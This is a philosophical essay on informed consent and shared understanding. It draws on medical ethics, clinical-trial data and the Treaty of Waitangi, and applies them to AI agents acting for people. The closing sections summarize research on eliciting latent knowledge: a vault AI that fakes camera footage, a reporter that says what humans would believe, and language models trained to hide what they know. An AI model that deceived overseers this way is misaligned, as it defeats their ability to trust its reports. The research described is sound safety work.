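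Dougherty thinks valid consent also requires some grasp of context. His main argument uses the case of a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic could pull the refugee out immediately, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who can do it safely, with a 10 percent risk that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The medic could also prop up the shelter with a beam that would crush the refugee's foot. The medic and the refugee share no language. The medic's gestures convey only the idea of moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

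The medic has hidden nothing and explained as much as anyone could, and the refugee knows what being moved is. Even so, Dougherty thinks the thumbs-up isn't valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the paralysis or the other options. The medic must therefore act in the refugee's best interests, much as if the refugee were unconscious. Dougherty argues that consent lets people waive their protection against others. If the standard for valid consent is too low, people lose that protection too easily, and if it is too high, they miss out on valuable dealings with one another. So a person must be in at least a certain position to make a given choice, and that minimum doesn't drop because the other party can't help them reach it. If Dougherty is right, S's best efforts to explain a plan to W may not be enough.

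The condition covers only central facts, such as the existence of major risks and other options. Miguel's consent was still probably invalid if the vaccine had serious risks. But the principle Dougherty uses to support the condition applies to someone who knows that the other person is badly placed to choose, and Dr. Llewellyn didn't know this until a week later. It is therefore unclear whether she wronged Miguel with the first injection, but she can't rely on that consent for a second one.

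This condition may rule out too much. Dougherty imagines a researcher in 1900 who gives a patient a radium enema when nobody knows that radium is dangerous. The researcher breaks no duty by failing to mention the danger. But if ignorance of a major risk invalidates the refugee's consent, it isn't clear why this patient's consent is valid. Dougherty could answer that the medic knows about the paralysis while the researcher knows nothing about radiation, so only the medic knowingly relies on consent given in ignorance. Or he could require the patient to know only that there may be undiscovered dangers. Neither answer would help S if S, like the medic, knows about a danger and can't explain it.

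### A fair chance to understand

Some philosophers focus less on what Miguel understood than on how Dr. Llewellyn treated him. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer (2011) argue that Faden and Beauchamp's account neglects how a study's risks and benefits should affect the standard for valid consent. They say the account keeps people who lack substantial understanding out of studies, even when joining would probably suit their preferences and help them, or at least do them no harm. They also think it is unfair to investigators, who are left unsure whether they may enroll someone and are held responsible for more of the participant's understanding than is reasonable.

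Miller and Wertheimer instead propose that valid consent depends on whether the investigator has treated the participant fairly. Miguel's consent was probably valid by this standard. Dr. Llewellyn explained the trial clearly and took questions, and nothing Miguel said before the injection suggested that he had misunderstood. But Miller and Wertheimer want the standard to reflect risks and benefits, so she might have owed him more care than she would owe someone giving a blood sample.

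Miller and Wertheimer also describe a woman who mishears a request to borrow her lawn blower as a request for her lawn mower, and says yes. She would not have lent the blower. They think whether we say that she consented matters less than whether the borrower may take the blower, and they think he may. Millum and Bromwich agree that he does nothing wrong, but they think the validity of her consent still matters. Suppose he had asked to keep the blower. Once the mistake came out, she would have a reason to ask for it back, which she wouldn't have if she had validly given it away.

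So a fair procedure can excuse S for an innocent mistake about what W meant, but it doesn't guarantee that W agreed to anything like what S has in mind. A very capable S may also be less able to claim that its mistake was innocent. Dr. Llewellyn couldn't see that Miguel was confused, but an AI system that predicts people well might detect his confusion immediately, and it would then hardly be fair for the system to rely on his yes.

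Gopal Sreenivasan asked in a 2003 article whether consent to research requires comprehension at all. As Millum and Bromwich report his argument, we require understanding to give competent adults a chance to protect their own interests. If reliable, independent reviewers have judged that the direct benefits of a trial justify its risks to participants, joining is in the participants' clinical interests whether or not they understand it. Sreenivasan argues that if we let people decline such a trial out of ignorance, we should also let them join out of ignorance. Researchers must still take reasonable steps to explain the trial, but participants need to understand only what it means to consent and, in basic terms, what they will undergo.

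The argument doesn't fit Miguel's case well. He was very unlikely to benefit, so the reviewers may have approved the trial mainly for the sake of future patients. Sreenivasan could appeal to the reasonable steps that Dr. Llewellyn took, but he would then rely on much the same idea of fairness as Miller and Wertheimer. His argument also depends on reviewers who can judge the risks for themselves. A hospital's ethics committee can usually do that for a vaccine, but if S alone can estimate the risks of its plan, W has no independent judgment to rely on.

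### Three minimal conditions

Millum and Bromwich defend the least demanding of these accounts. They think a person has to understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to consent to.

The first two conditions separate consent from other things people do with words and gestures. If a patient mishears a request to draw his blood as a question about the traffic, his "yes" isn't consent. He also has to know, for example, that signing on a particular line counts as giving permission.

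The third condition is more difficult, because any act has countless true descriptions. A blood draw can be described as "doing something to your body" or as moving a steel cylinder in a certain direction at a certain speed. Millum and Bromwich choose the description that captures how the consent will change what the two people may do to each other. The patient has to know that the doctor will put a needle in his arm and take out blood, because she may not do either without permission. If he thinks she is an amateur artist who wants to sketch his blood, he has not permitted the needle. They must share this understanding, which can be difficult for people with different concepts.

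The patient doesn't need to understand the risks or the doctor's purpose. People lend their cars for an hour without knowing what the borrower wants them for. Miguel knew that Dr. Llewellyn was asking for his consent and how to give it. He also knew that the trial involved injections of an experimental vaccine. The account implies that his consent was valid if she told him what she should have and did not mislead him.

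In a later paper, *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), Millum and Bromwich consider someone who understands even less. Billy has epilepsy that drugs don't control, and doctors invite him to join an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window while a doctor explains the trial, barely skims the form and asks nothing, though he does realize that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside. Millum and Bromwich agree that it seems wrong to enroll him, but they think his consent may still be valid if the doctor explained the trial in a way he could have followed. They object to enrolling him because of a separate duty to help people make good decisions, which is generally less strict than the duty to obtain valid consent but becomes stricter as the stakes rise.

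The same duty would require Dr. Llewellyn to talk to Miguel again before his next injection. The rival accounts therefore largely agree on what she should do once she learns of his mistake, but they disagree about whether the first injection violated his rights. That disagreement matters more when the stronger party has no duty of care. A doctor has professional duties to her patients, but a company that sells an AI agent may owe its customers much less. Suppose a customer knows what the agent will do to her files but skimmed past a clear warning that it might destroy them. On the minimal account, she has validly consented to that danger even though she never noticed it.

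Beauchamp (2017), in *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, defends the autonomy-based view that he developed with Faden. He was answering a proposal that analyzes consent by its functions, but his reply also counts against the minimal account. One of his seven elements of informed consent is understanding both the disclosed information and the plan that the professional recommends. Miguel's yes lacked this element, so Beauchamp could say that Millum and Bromwich have described something less than informed consent.

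Millum and Bromwich accept that some purposes of the consent process in medicine, such as helping patients choose well, call for more understanding. But they think one of its main purposes is to make sure that doctors don't act on people without permission, and they challenge medical ethicists to explain why permission should require more understanding in a hospital than elsewhere. If the explanation is that more is at stake in a hospital, then the standard should follow the stakes elsewhere too, and someone who lends her car to a reckless driver would also have to understand the risk.

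Even the minimal account may require too much understanding. In Dougherty's example, Taylor asks to do something to Cameron as a surprise, and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to consent to whatever the surprise turns out to be, despite having almost no idea what it is. If so, either people can consent to an act without understanding even a basic description of it, or "a surprise" is enough of a description and the account's condition rules out almost nothing.

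A defender of the condition can reply that Cameron has a rough idea of the sorts of things people do as surprises. If Taylor throws a punch, Cameron can reasonably complain that they hadn't agreed to this, because Cameron consented to a broad class of acts that doesn't include punches. Dougherty then gives a harder case, in which Taylor makes Cameron's fingers curl up by stroking a tendon in Cameron's forearm, which Cameron had no idea was possible. The defender can answer that nobody can consent to an act so new to them, but that Taylor may go ahead because Cameron wanted a new experience. Dougherty finds the debate finely balanced, but he leans toward the defender's side and tentatively endorses the condition.

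The programmer with the billing database could face both versions. If she tells her agent to do whatever makes the database faster, she has in mind the usual changes, such as adding an index or deleting old logs. If the agent moves her customers' records to another company's servers, she can complain just as Cameron could about the punch. But an agent might also think of a step no engineer has ever considered. If she can't consent to such a step in advance, the agent would have to guess what she wants, or come back and describe it to her.

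### What tests of capacity measure

Doctors sometimes doubt whether a patient is able to make a decision, which is separate from whether he understood a particular explanation. The usual assessment covers four abilities distinguished by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. A patient shows *understanding* if he can explain in his own words what the doctor told him. *Appreciation* means seeing that the information applies to him. Someone who can explain how chemotherapy shrinks tumors but denies that he has cancer may understand without appreciating. *Reasoning* is the ability to compare the options and their consequences in light of what he cares about. Finally, he must be able to *express a choice* and keep to it long enough for others to act on it.

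These tests, like Wikler's threshold, don't compare the patient with his doctor, so a brilliant surgeon's patient doesn't need a higher score than a mediocre surgeon's patient. Dougherty similarly holds that valid consent requires a minimum capacity that doesn't depend on what the other party can do to help. A young child may lack the capacity to consent to an operation even if nobody could have explained it better.

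A capability gap can still affect the result indirectly, because S chooses the plan and usually writes the explanation. Passing also shows only that W is able to understand, not that W has understood. Miguel might have passed all four tests on the day he signed, and even repeated the list of risks to Dr. Llewellyn, without ever connecting those risks with his own body.

### What people in clinical trials understand

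Many people in clinical trials understand no more than Miguel did. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of 135 groups of participants, some of them parents consenting for their children. Only 54.9 percent could name at least one risk of their trial. Understanding had not improved over thirty years. The table gives some of the other results and, for each fact, lists the accounts on which failing to understand it would threaten the validity of consent.

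| What participants understood | Share | Where missing it threatens validity |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | Substantial understanding |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | Every account, including the minimal one |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | Substantial understanding, and probably Dougherty's context condition |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | Substantial understanding, and Dougherty's context condition if the risks are major |
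| Other treatment was available if they left | 64.1% | Substantial understanding and Dougherty's context condition |
| Chance decided which treatment they got | 52.1% | Substantial understanding, if it would matter to their decision |

The figures partly measure memory. In the largest study that Tam and colleagues included, interviewers questioned 1,789 people about five years after the trial, while researchers in some other studies questioned participants within an hour or within two days. Some participants who gave wrong answers had probably understood the facts when they signed.

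Another, more recent systematic review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also found that patients' comprehension of the basic parts of consent is limited. *Trial participants' self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets* reports that people often compare randomization to picking names out of a hat, but few fully understand its purpose. The worst figures come from a malnutrition survey, not a clinical trial, in a conflict-affected part of Ethiopia. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports that only 26.3 percent of participants understood that the survey was for research, and 27 percent knew that they could withdraw.

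If valid consent requires substantial understanding, a large share of medical research probably goes ahead without valid consent. Dougherty draws no general conclusion, because he thinks the validity of consent depends on which facts people miss. Not understanding the purpose of randomization may be harmless in a trial of two similar drugs, but not understanding a one-in-ten chance of liver failure is not. On the fair transaction model, we can't conclude much about validity from the percentage of participants who understood until we know how well the investigators explained the study.

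Millum and Bromwich think the number of participants whose consent was invalid may be quite small, but the data don't clearly support this, even if their account is correct. About a quarter of the participants did not understand that taking part was voluntary. Someone who thinks he has no choice doesn't know that he is giving permission, or that he could refuse it, so he fails Millum and Bromwich's first two conditions. He is like Faden and Beauchamp's schoolchild, who submits to a spanking without authorizing it. *Patients’ knowledge about their involvement in clinical trials* reports that around 5 to 10 percent of participants did not know they were in a study, and that more than 24 percent simply trusted the medical decision to enroll them. Consent can be valid when a patient trusts a doctor's recommendation, but not when he believes the doctor has already made the decision.

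Experts seem unsure how much participants must understand. Millum and Bromwich describe a 2019 study in which a panel agreed on what people must understand before they consent to a biobank, which stores samples for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still missed some of it after reviewing the information and retaking the test. On several items, over 30 percent of the panel were unwilling to exclude the people who had missed them. Millum and Bromwich suggest that the experts were lenient because they saw that little could go wrong for people who donate to a biobank. That gives no reason to expect the same leniency about Miguel's vaccine.

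### Experiences nobody can know in advance

Some things remain hard to understand even after a perfect explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of transformative experiences, which radically change what people know or who they are, including what they value. Nobody can fully comprehend such an experience before having it, which raises the question of whether anyone can consent to one.

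Millum and Bromwich hold that a person can validly consent to an experience without knowing what it will feel like. In one of their examples, Ezra agrees to have sex for the first time with his partner, Daria, and afterwards finds it underwhelming. He could not have known beforehand what it would be like, but he understood how and where she was proposing to touch him, which was what he needed to understand to waive his right against it.

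Experiences that change a person's values are harder to reconcile with the view that consent requires understanding the risks and benefits. Suppose a brain implant would relieve Billy's epilepsy but might also make him care much less about his friends. He can't weigh this the way he would weigh a rash, because he may not mind the change once it has happened. He could still learn that the change is possible, how often it happens and what earlier patients say about it. Their reports would be of limited help, because patients who no longer care about their friends might well say they are content. But he would know that he was risking something he now values, which may be enough to meet Dougherty's condition.

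### Knowing what one does not understand

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal that would let people consent despite poor comprehension, provided they know it is poor. Keren and Lev (2022) think such consent can be valid if patients accordingly withhold judgment. In Villiger's version (2024), consent can be valid if patients know how little they understand and still prefer to go ahead.

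Miguel meets neither standard, because he didn't know he was missing anything. But suppose he had told Dr. Llewellyn that he couldn't follow the part about the risks, but knew there were some and wanted the injection anyway. His consent would be much more convincing, even though he would know no more about how the vaccine might harm him.

Dougherty accepts something similar for facts outside his context condition. If the doctor has explained properly and the patient has tried and failed to understand, the patient can take on the risk of not understanding. One objection is that people can't accept a danger they know nothing about. For example, a novice diver who doesn't realize that deep water puts the body under pressure can't knowingly accept the dangers of pressure. Dougherty replies that a person can know that bad outcomes are possible, and roughly how likely and bad they are, without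 knowing what they are. That rough knowledge can be enough. The refugee doesn't have that knowledge, so can't take on the risk of paralysis by giving a thumbs-up.

This could help the programmer with step fourteen. Suppose the agent tells her that the step has about a one in a thousand chance of losing a day's invoices, for reasons it can't explain to her. She knows what she might lose and roughly how likely that is, so she can decide whether a faster database is worth it. She still has to trust the agent's figure, unless she can check it some other way. If the agent could not tell her how bad the outcome might be, she would still know that she was ignorant, but it would be hard to say what risk she had accepted.

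## Agreements between people with different concepts

W can accept a risk without knowing exactly what it is. But W still has to permit a particular act, and S may have a different act in mind. If they use the same words for both acts, they may not notice the difference until S has acted.

### Consent under a description

In the Greek myth, Oedipus agrees to marry the queen of Thebes. She is his mother, so he marries his mother, but nobody would say he agreed to marry his mother. Philosophers call phrases like "he agreed to" referentially opaque, which means swapping one correct description of a thing for another can turn a true sentence into a false one.

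O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that people consent to an act under a description that covers only part of what will happen. Even if the description is accurate, their consent doesn't automatically extend to what it logically implies, what the act will cause, or the details of how someone carries it out. She argues that medical ethics has never dealt properly with this feature of consent, a point she later developed with Neil Manson. In one of her examples, a patient agrees to a genetic test without learning what a positive result would mean. The patient has consented to the test but not to receiving the bad news. Similarly, members of the Havasupai Tribe later said that giving blood for diabetes research had not meant agreeing to research on schizophrenia.

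O'Neill thinks tacit consent would cover far too much if it were used, as some people hope, to cover whatever express consent leaves out, because people would then count as consenting to everything they failed to protest. A patient may keep quiet because he hasn't noticed what is happening or is afraid of what will happen if he objects. She concludes that consent can justify rather little, because people generally don't consent to much.

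Limiting consent to what a person had in mind may go too far, because every real act has details that its description leaves out. A man who lets a nurse take his blood hasn't thought about which factory made the needle, yet she doesn't need to ask him about it. If she had to ask about every such detail, she could hardly take his blood at all. O'Neill is right that consent doesn't automatically extend to these details, but it must extend to some of them, and she leaves open which ones.

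### Big Needle

The last of Millum and Bromwich's three minimal conditions requires the two parties to share an understanding of the act. They test this condition on a case they call Big Needle.

Dr. Al-Bishi wants to take a small piece of muscle from Vincent's arm. She explains that she will use a needle, offers to show him the equipment and describes the needle accurately on the form he signs. Vincent is squeamish and doesn't look. He imagines the thin hypodermic needle that nurses use to draw blood, but this biopsy requires a gun needle, which is so much wider that he would have refused if he had known. When she asks if she may insert a needle into his arm, he says yes and looks away until he feels it go in.

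Dr. Al-Bishi probably did nothing wrong, since she had no reason to suspect a mistake. It is harder to say whether Vincent's consent was valid. The fact that he and the doctor were picturing different needles may not be enough to invalidate it, because people can understand each other while picturing different things. When Freya texts Massimo that she is outside in her car, he understands her message even though he imagines a red Corvette and her car is a white Mini.

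Agreeing on what a word means isn't enough to establish consent. Vincent knows what "needle" means and would agree that a gun needle is a needle, but that doesn't show he consented to one. He would say the same of a gramophone needle, and Dr. Al-Bishi may not put one of those in his arm.

Millum and Bromwich draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how speakers convey more than their words literally mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, so they expect her remarks to be relevant and as informative as the conversation requires. Just before a biopsy, a doctor can say "needle" without adding "medical" because a cooperative doctor would mean a medical needle. But if she has been calming Vincent by showing him her embroidery and then asks to insert a needle, he may think she is joking about the one in her hand. Following the philosopher Jennifer Saul, Millum and Bromwich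 hold that a speaker communicates something only if she tries to convey it and her listener takes her to be conveying it. Vincent permits only what falls within that overlap, which depends on how specifically each of them understands "needle".

| What Dr. Al-Bishi means | What Vincent takes her to mean | What he has permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A gun needle | Any medical needle | The gun needle |
| Any medical needle | A hypodermic needle | A hypodermic needle only |
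| A gun needle | A hypodermic needle | Nothing |

Vincent can permit the gun needle even if he has never heard of one. Millum and Bromwich imagine Dr. Al-Bishi asking him whether the medical needle is on the tray. He can look and correctly nod, though he is amazed that anyone makes medical needles like that. He lacks her concept, but his broader one includes the needle she means, and they think a layperson's way of sorting needles is as good as an expert's for this purpose. This is encouraging for W, who will often lack S's finer distinctions, but also a little alarming, because W's broad concept may include things W would have refused if S had described them.

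It can be hard to tell what Vincent took the doctor to mean. He pictured a hypodermic needle, but that doesn't show he thought she was asking only about hypodermic needles. His reaction to the gun needle might help. If he says he didn't know needles came in that size, he probably took her to mean any medical needle. If he says this isn't what she asked about, he probably thought she meant only a hypodermic. Millum and Bromwich accept that people sometimes find out only by asking more questions.

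### When each side fills the gaps differently

Vincent can work out what kind of needle Dr. Al-Bishi means because he knows what usually happens in a clinic. Millum and Bromwich say their argument doesn't depend on Grice and would work equally well with Robert Stalnaker's theory of "common ground", roughly the information that both parties take for granted. But parties with different concepts may not have much common ground.

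Dougherty's refugee and medic, who share no language, are an extreme case. The thumbs-up could count for more on Millum and Bromwich's account than on Dougherty's, because the two people's understanding seems to overlap at least on the fact that the medic is proposing to move the refugee. This assumes that a thumbs-up means yes to both of them, and that the refugee took the gestures as a question rather than as an explanation of what was about to happen.

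When parties share a language, their misunderstandings can be harder to notice. *Consent in organ transplantation* cites a warning from Jessica Berg and colleagues that informed consent may lose its impact when the parties have no common framework for interpreting the situation, such as when they conceive of illness differently. Suppose a doctor asks to treat a man's infection. He thinks of illness as an imbalance in the whole body, so he thinks she is offering to restore the balance, and he expects to stop the treatment when he feels well. She means that she will kill certain bacteria, which takes ten days of pills however he feels. Each of them hears an ordinary, relevant remark. Grice's assumption that speakers are cooperative makes the mistake worse, because each uses their own background to fill in what was left unsaid and then attributes the result to the other.

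They could still reach an agreement. Both understand what it means to take two pills a day for ten days, and he can agree to that without changing his mind about illness. They need to share a description of what she is asking him to permit, even if they disagree about why it works.

### Two texts at Waitangi

In February 1840, the British naval officer William Hobson asked Māori chiefs, or rangatira, to sign a treaty with Queen Victoria at Waitangi, in the north of New Zealand. The British had drafted it in English, and the missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward translated it into Māori overnight. The two texts differ most in their first two articles.

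In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" to the Queen, who guarantees them possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property. In the Māori text, they give the Queen *kāwanatanga* over their lands. The word comes from *kāwana*, the Māori form of "governor", and translators usually render it as "government" or "governorship". The Queen guarantees them *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasured possessions. A chief who relied on the Māori text would therefore accept a governor's rule but keep his own authority as a chief, whereas under the English text he would give up supreme power and keep his property.

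The rangatira had met the word *kāwanatanga* before the treaty. In 1835, northern rangatira signed a declaration of independence, which the Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti* (2014) examines alongside the treaty. The declaration's Māori text used *kīngitanga* and *mana* for sovereign power, and *kāwanatanga* for functions of government, which nobody could exercise in their territories except under their authority. So in the treaty, the British asked them for something that the declaration had placed beneath their own power. The rangatira also knew of governors in Sydney, who dealt mainly with British settlers.

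Between 43 and 46 rangatira (chiefs) signed at Waitangi on 6 February, six at Waimate on 10 February and 64 at Mangungu on 12 February. British agents took copies around the country over the following months, and about 540 chiefs eventually signed, all but 39 of them on the Māori text. These numbers are a reason to favor the Māori text, but they don't show what the signatories understood. A chief could have signed the Māori text after hearing a clear explanation of sovereignty, or signed the English text without being able to read it, so what the British told them also matters.

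### The boundary they shared

The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that inquires into Māori claims against the Crown, summarizes its finding on the northern signings in *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014). Britain wanted the power to make and enforce law over everyone in New Zealand, but Hobson and his agents did not explain this clearly. They emphasized that the Governor would control British subjects and so protect Māori. On 5 February, after hearing the Māori text, the rangatira (chiefs) asked in speeches for further assurances, including that the Governor would be their equal. The Tribunal concluded that they signed on that basis.

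Both sides therefore understood that the Governor would have authority over British subjects. The rangatira agreed to land transactions with the Crown, which promised to investigate earlier transactions and return any land that buyers had not properly acquired. They also seem to have agreed that the Crown would protect them from foreign threats and represent them abroad where necessary. But Britain thought it was acquiring authority over Māori people and territory, while the rangatira thought they were keeping it. Where Māori and settlers lived together, the rangatira would have expected to negotiate authority case by case.

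In Big Needle, the doctor means a gun needle and the patient hears "hypodermic". If sovereignty cannot be divided, Hobson and the rangatira misunderstood each other in the same way, since he was asking for one thing and they heard a request for another. They would have agreed to nothing, and the Governor could not even have relied on the treaty to police British sailors. The Tribunal's finding is more plausible because power over people can be divided. A governor can police settlers without policing Māori, whereas a doctor can't insert only the thin part of a thick needle. An agreement can survive a serious misunderstanding if W recognizes part of what S wants and would accept that part on its own.

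Missing concepts may not have been the main problem. Māori may have had no exact counterpart to British sovereignty, but the rangatira came close to describing it when they asked whether the Governor would be above them. Hobson could have told them that he would be able to punish their people under laws the rangatira had not made. They had every concept they needed to understand that, and probably to refuse it. They also had reason to think that someone who meant to be above them would say so when asked.

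The Waitangi Tribunal held Britain, which had drafted and explained the treaty, responsible for making it clear. The Tribunal based its reading of the agreement on what the rangatira were prepared to accept, given Hobson's proposals and assurances, not on what Britain intended but failed to explain.

The finding remains contested. It reversed what the Tribunal had said in earlier reports, as the NZ Herald points out, and it covers only the February signings, which account for about a fifth of the signatures. The Hokianga scholar Patu Hohepa went further than the Tribunal, calling the English version "fraudulent and absolutely not a translation" of the Māori one, according to the Northland Age. A failure to explain can be fraud, but it can also come from haste or from assuming that everyone knows what a governor does. In *The English Text of the Treaty of Waitangi* (2022), Ned Fletcher argues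 that the British drafters themselves expected Māori to go on largely governing themselves. If he is right, the two sides' understandings were closer in 1840 than the English wording suggests, and much of the difference arose later, when governments read "sovereignty" more broadly.

### Holding the drafter to the other side's understanding

American courts have a rule for interpreting treaties with Native American tribes. In 1854 and 1855, Isaac Stevens, the governor of Washington Territory, made treaties with tribes in the Pacific Northwest. The tribes gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. Most of the tribal members present did not know English, so an interpreter explained the terms in Chinook Jargon, a trading language with a small vocabulary and simple grammar.

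By the twentieth century, other fishers were catching most of the salmon. The state of Washington argued that the treaties only gave tribal members the same chance to fish as everyone else. In *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Association* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the treaties secured the tribes a share of the harvest, enough for a moderate living but no more than half. It reasoned that courts must read such treaties as the tribes would naturally have understood them, because the United States had been the more skilled negotiator and knew the language of the written treaties better. The tribes lived on salmon, so they would hardly have thought they were keeping only an equal chance to fish, even if there were no fish left to catch.

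*Herrera v. Wyoming* (2019) applied the same rule to hunting. An 1868 treaty let the Crow Tribe hunt on the "unoccupied lands of the United States". Clayvin Herrera, a member of the tribe, followed elk from the Crow reservation in Montana into Bighorn National Forest in Wyoming, and a Wyoming jury convicted him of hunting out of season. The state argued that the land had become occupied when the government made it a national forest. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this did not by itself make the land occupied, because the Crow would have understood "unoccupied" to mean free of settlement by non-Indians. The Court did not decide whether the spot where Herrera hunted was occupied.

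Millum and Bromwich's account depends on what each party actually took the other to mean, whereas under the treaty rule the Court holds one party to what the other would have understood, even if the first party meant something else. So the rule can create obligations that nobody had in mind. In the fishing case, the Court admitted that neither side in the 1850s had expected salmon to run short, or meant to decide how to divide them if they did. Nobody at the treaty councils had agreed to a half share, so the judges had to work out a fair division from the treaties' purpose.

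Contract law has a related rule called *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". When a term has two reasonable meanings, courts generally prefer the one worse for the party who wrote it. Suppose an insurance policy covers jewelry stolen "from the home", and a thief takes a ring from a garden shed. A court that found both readings reasonable would probably make the insurer pay, because the insurer chose the words and could easily have written "from inside the house". The owner could win even if she had never read the policy.

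*Contra proferentem* therefore decides which party bears the loss when language is unclear, not what the parties agreed. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). A lower court had read an ambiguous employment contract against the company that drafted it, and concluded that the company had agreed to arbitrate its employees' claims as a group. The Supreme Court reversed. It said that the rule applies only after a court has failed to work out what the parties intended, so it could not supply the consent that group arbitration requires, even though the company was the stronger party.

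### What a court can give back

The treaty rule worked fairly well for the tribes in Washington because there were still salmon to divide. But it could not return the fish that other people had already caught, or let the tribes decide again whether to give up their land. If Vincent sues Dr. Al-Bishi, a favorable reading of the consent form might win him money, but it can't undo the biopsy. Rules like these work best when the act continues over time, or when money can make up for it. Before a single irreversible act, S has to find out what W understood.

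They also require someone who can make the stronger party comply. The United States Congress can override a treaty with a tribe if it makes its intention clear. After the Waitangi Tribunal's finding in 2014, the minister responsible for treaty settlements, Chris Finlayson, said there was no question that the Crown had sovereignty in New Zealand. In 2022, the Waitangi Tribunal's *Tribunal releases report on Te Paparahi o Te Raki inquiry* announced a further finding that the Crown's dealings with northern Māori between 1840 and 1900 had breached the principles of the treaty and caused them severe and lasting harm. Te Ao Māori News (2025) reported that the Tribunal wanted legislation to make local authorities enter into partnership agreements with Māori, but that its recommendations are not legally binding.

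A court also needs a way to tell what the weaker party would have understood. The Tribunal had the Māori text and accounts of the rangatira's speeches. Suppose the programmer's agent asks to delete "stale records" from the billing database. She thinks this means duplicates and agrees, but the agent deletes the records of every customer who hasn't paid for anything in two years. A court could ask other programmers what they would have taken "stale" to mean, and make the company that sells the agent pay for the loss. But suppose the agent had picked the records by a pattern no programmer has a concept for, and used "stale" as the nearest English word. Other programmers could say what the word meant to them, but not which records belong in the agent's category. The court might still make the company pay, but it would have no good way to tell which deletions, if any, she had permitted.

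## Putting a machine's plan into human concepts

When the agent asks to delete "stale" records, it may have picked the English word closest to its own category, or the word most likely to get the request approved. The programmer can't tell which from the word alone. AI safety researchers call this problem "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it has worked out even when nobody can check the answer.

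### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault's machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so the system operates it. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video would look good to a person. The owner can follow some of these plans, but many are far too complicated for her. One of the complicated plans keeps the diamond safe. Another lets a thief take it but shows the camera a picture of a diamond, so the two videos look the same to her.

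The owner could add cameras. Christiano and his coauthors think that's sensible, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera, and an owner who needs more and more sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system is in a bad position. They would rather ask the system. If it correctly predicts what the camera will show after a thief has tampered with it, its calculations must somewhere take the tampering into account. Engineers could train a second component, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond would still be on its pedestal. If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without finding out how the theft would work.

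With a reliable reporter, W would no longer need to understand S's plan, only the answers to W's own questions about it.

### Two reporters with the same score

The engineers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. They might let a weak AI run the vault for a while, so that any tampering is obvious, and reward the reporter for correct answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that would do equally well in this training.

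Suppose the system tracks what is at each point in space, while the owner thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The *direct translator* finds the diamond among the system's coordinates and reports which of the owner's categories that location falls under. The *human simulator* reports what a person watching the predicted video would believe, without using the coordinates.

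| What happens | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? | Answer the engineers would reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | Yes | Yes, if they trust the video |

The engineers can be confident only about cases like the first two, where the truth is also what a careful viewer would believe. The reporters score the same on those cases. If the training data includes a few faked videos labeled with the wrong answers, the simulator scores higher because it copies the engineers' mistakes.

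A simulator can mislead people without being hostile. It resembles an interpreter who tells her client whatever he would have guessed the speaker was saying. If he checked her on the sentences he could follow himself, he would never find a mistake.

Christiano and colleagues test each possible remedy by trying to imagine a case in which it fails. One remedy is for a person to tamper with the camera and then label the video truthfully, since they know what they did. But a simulator could match those labels by reasoning as well as the best possible human observer. It would then miss only tricks that no human could recognize, such as those that exploit physical principles people don't understand.

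The engineers could also favor simpler reporters, because a translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while a simulator needs a model of how people think. But if the system's picture of the world becomes complicated enough, the dictionary may grow longer than the model of a person. These are worst cases, so they show only that a remedy could fail.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from the group behind the original report, gives an honorable mention to another idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary when the world changes but the video doesn't. For example, the diamond might be safe in one world, while in another a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to show the same video. The simulator must give the same answers in both worlds, so this reward would penalize it. However, a reporter might also earn the reward by varying its answers for some irrelevant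 reason.

### Hidden knowledge in real models

Researchers have since looked for hidden knowledge in language models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews work in which simple readouts of a model's internal activity recovered correct answers even when the model had given wrong ones. The paper proposes training a second persona inside the model, which can draw on the model's internal states. Other researchers train a separate program to decode those states.

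Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers tried various ways of helping an auditor guess the secret. The most effective in every setting was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

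*MechELK* (2026) describes a method for extracting knowledge from inside a model. It locates the parts that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, checks that they affect the output, and then draws the knowledge out. The preprint reports success in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's visible answer was wrong or evasive. That figure is impressive if it holds up, but an owner who relied on the method would still miss more than a fifth of such cases.

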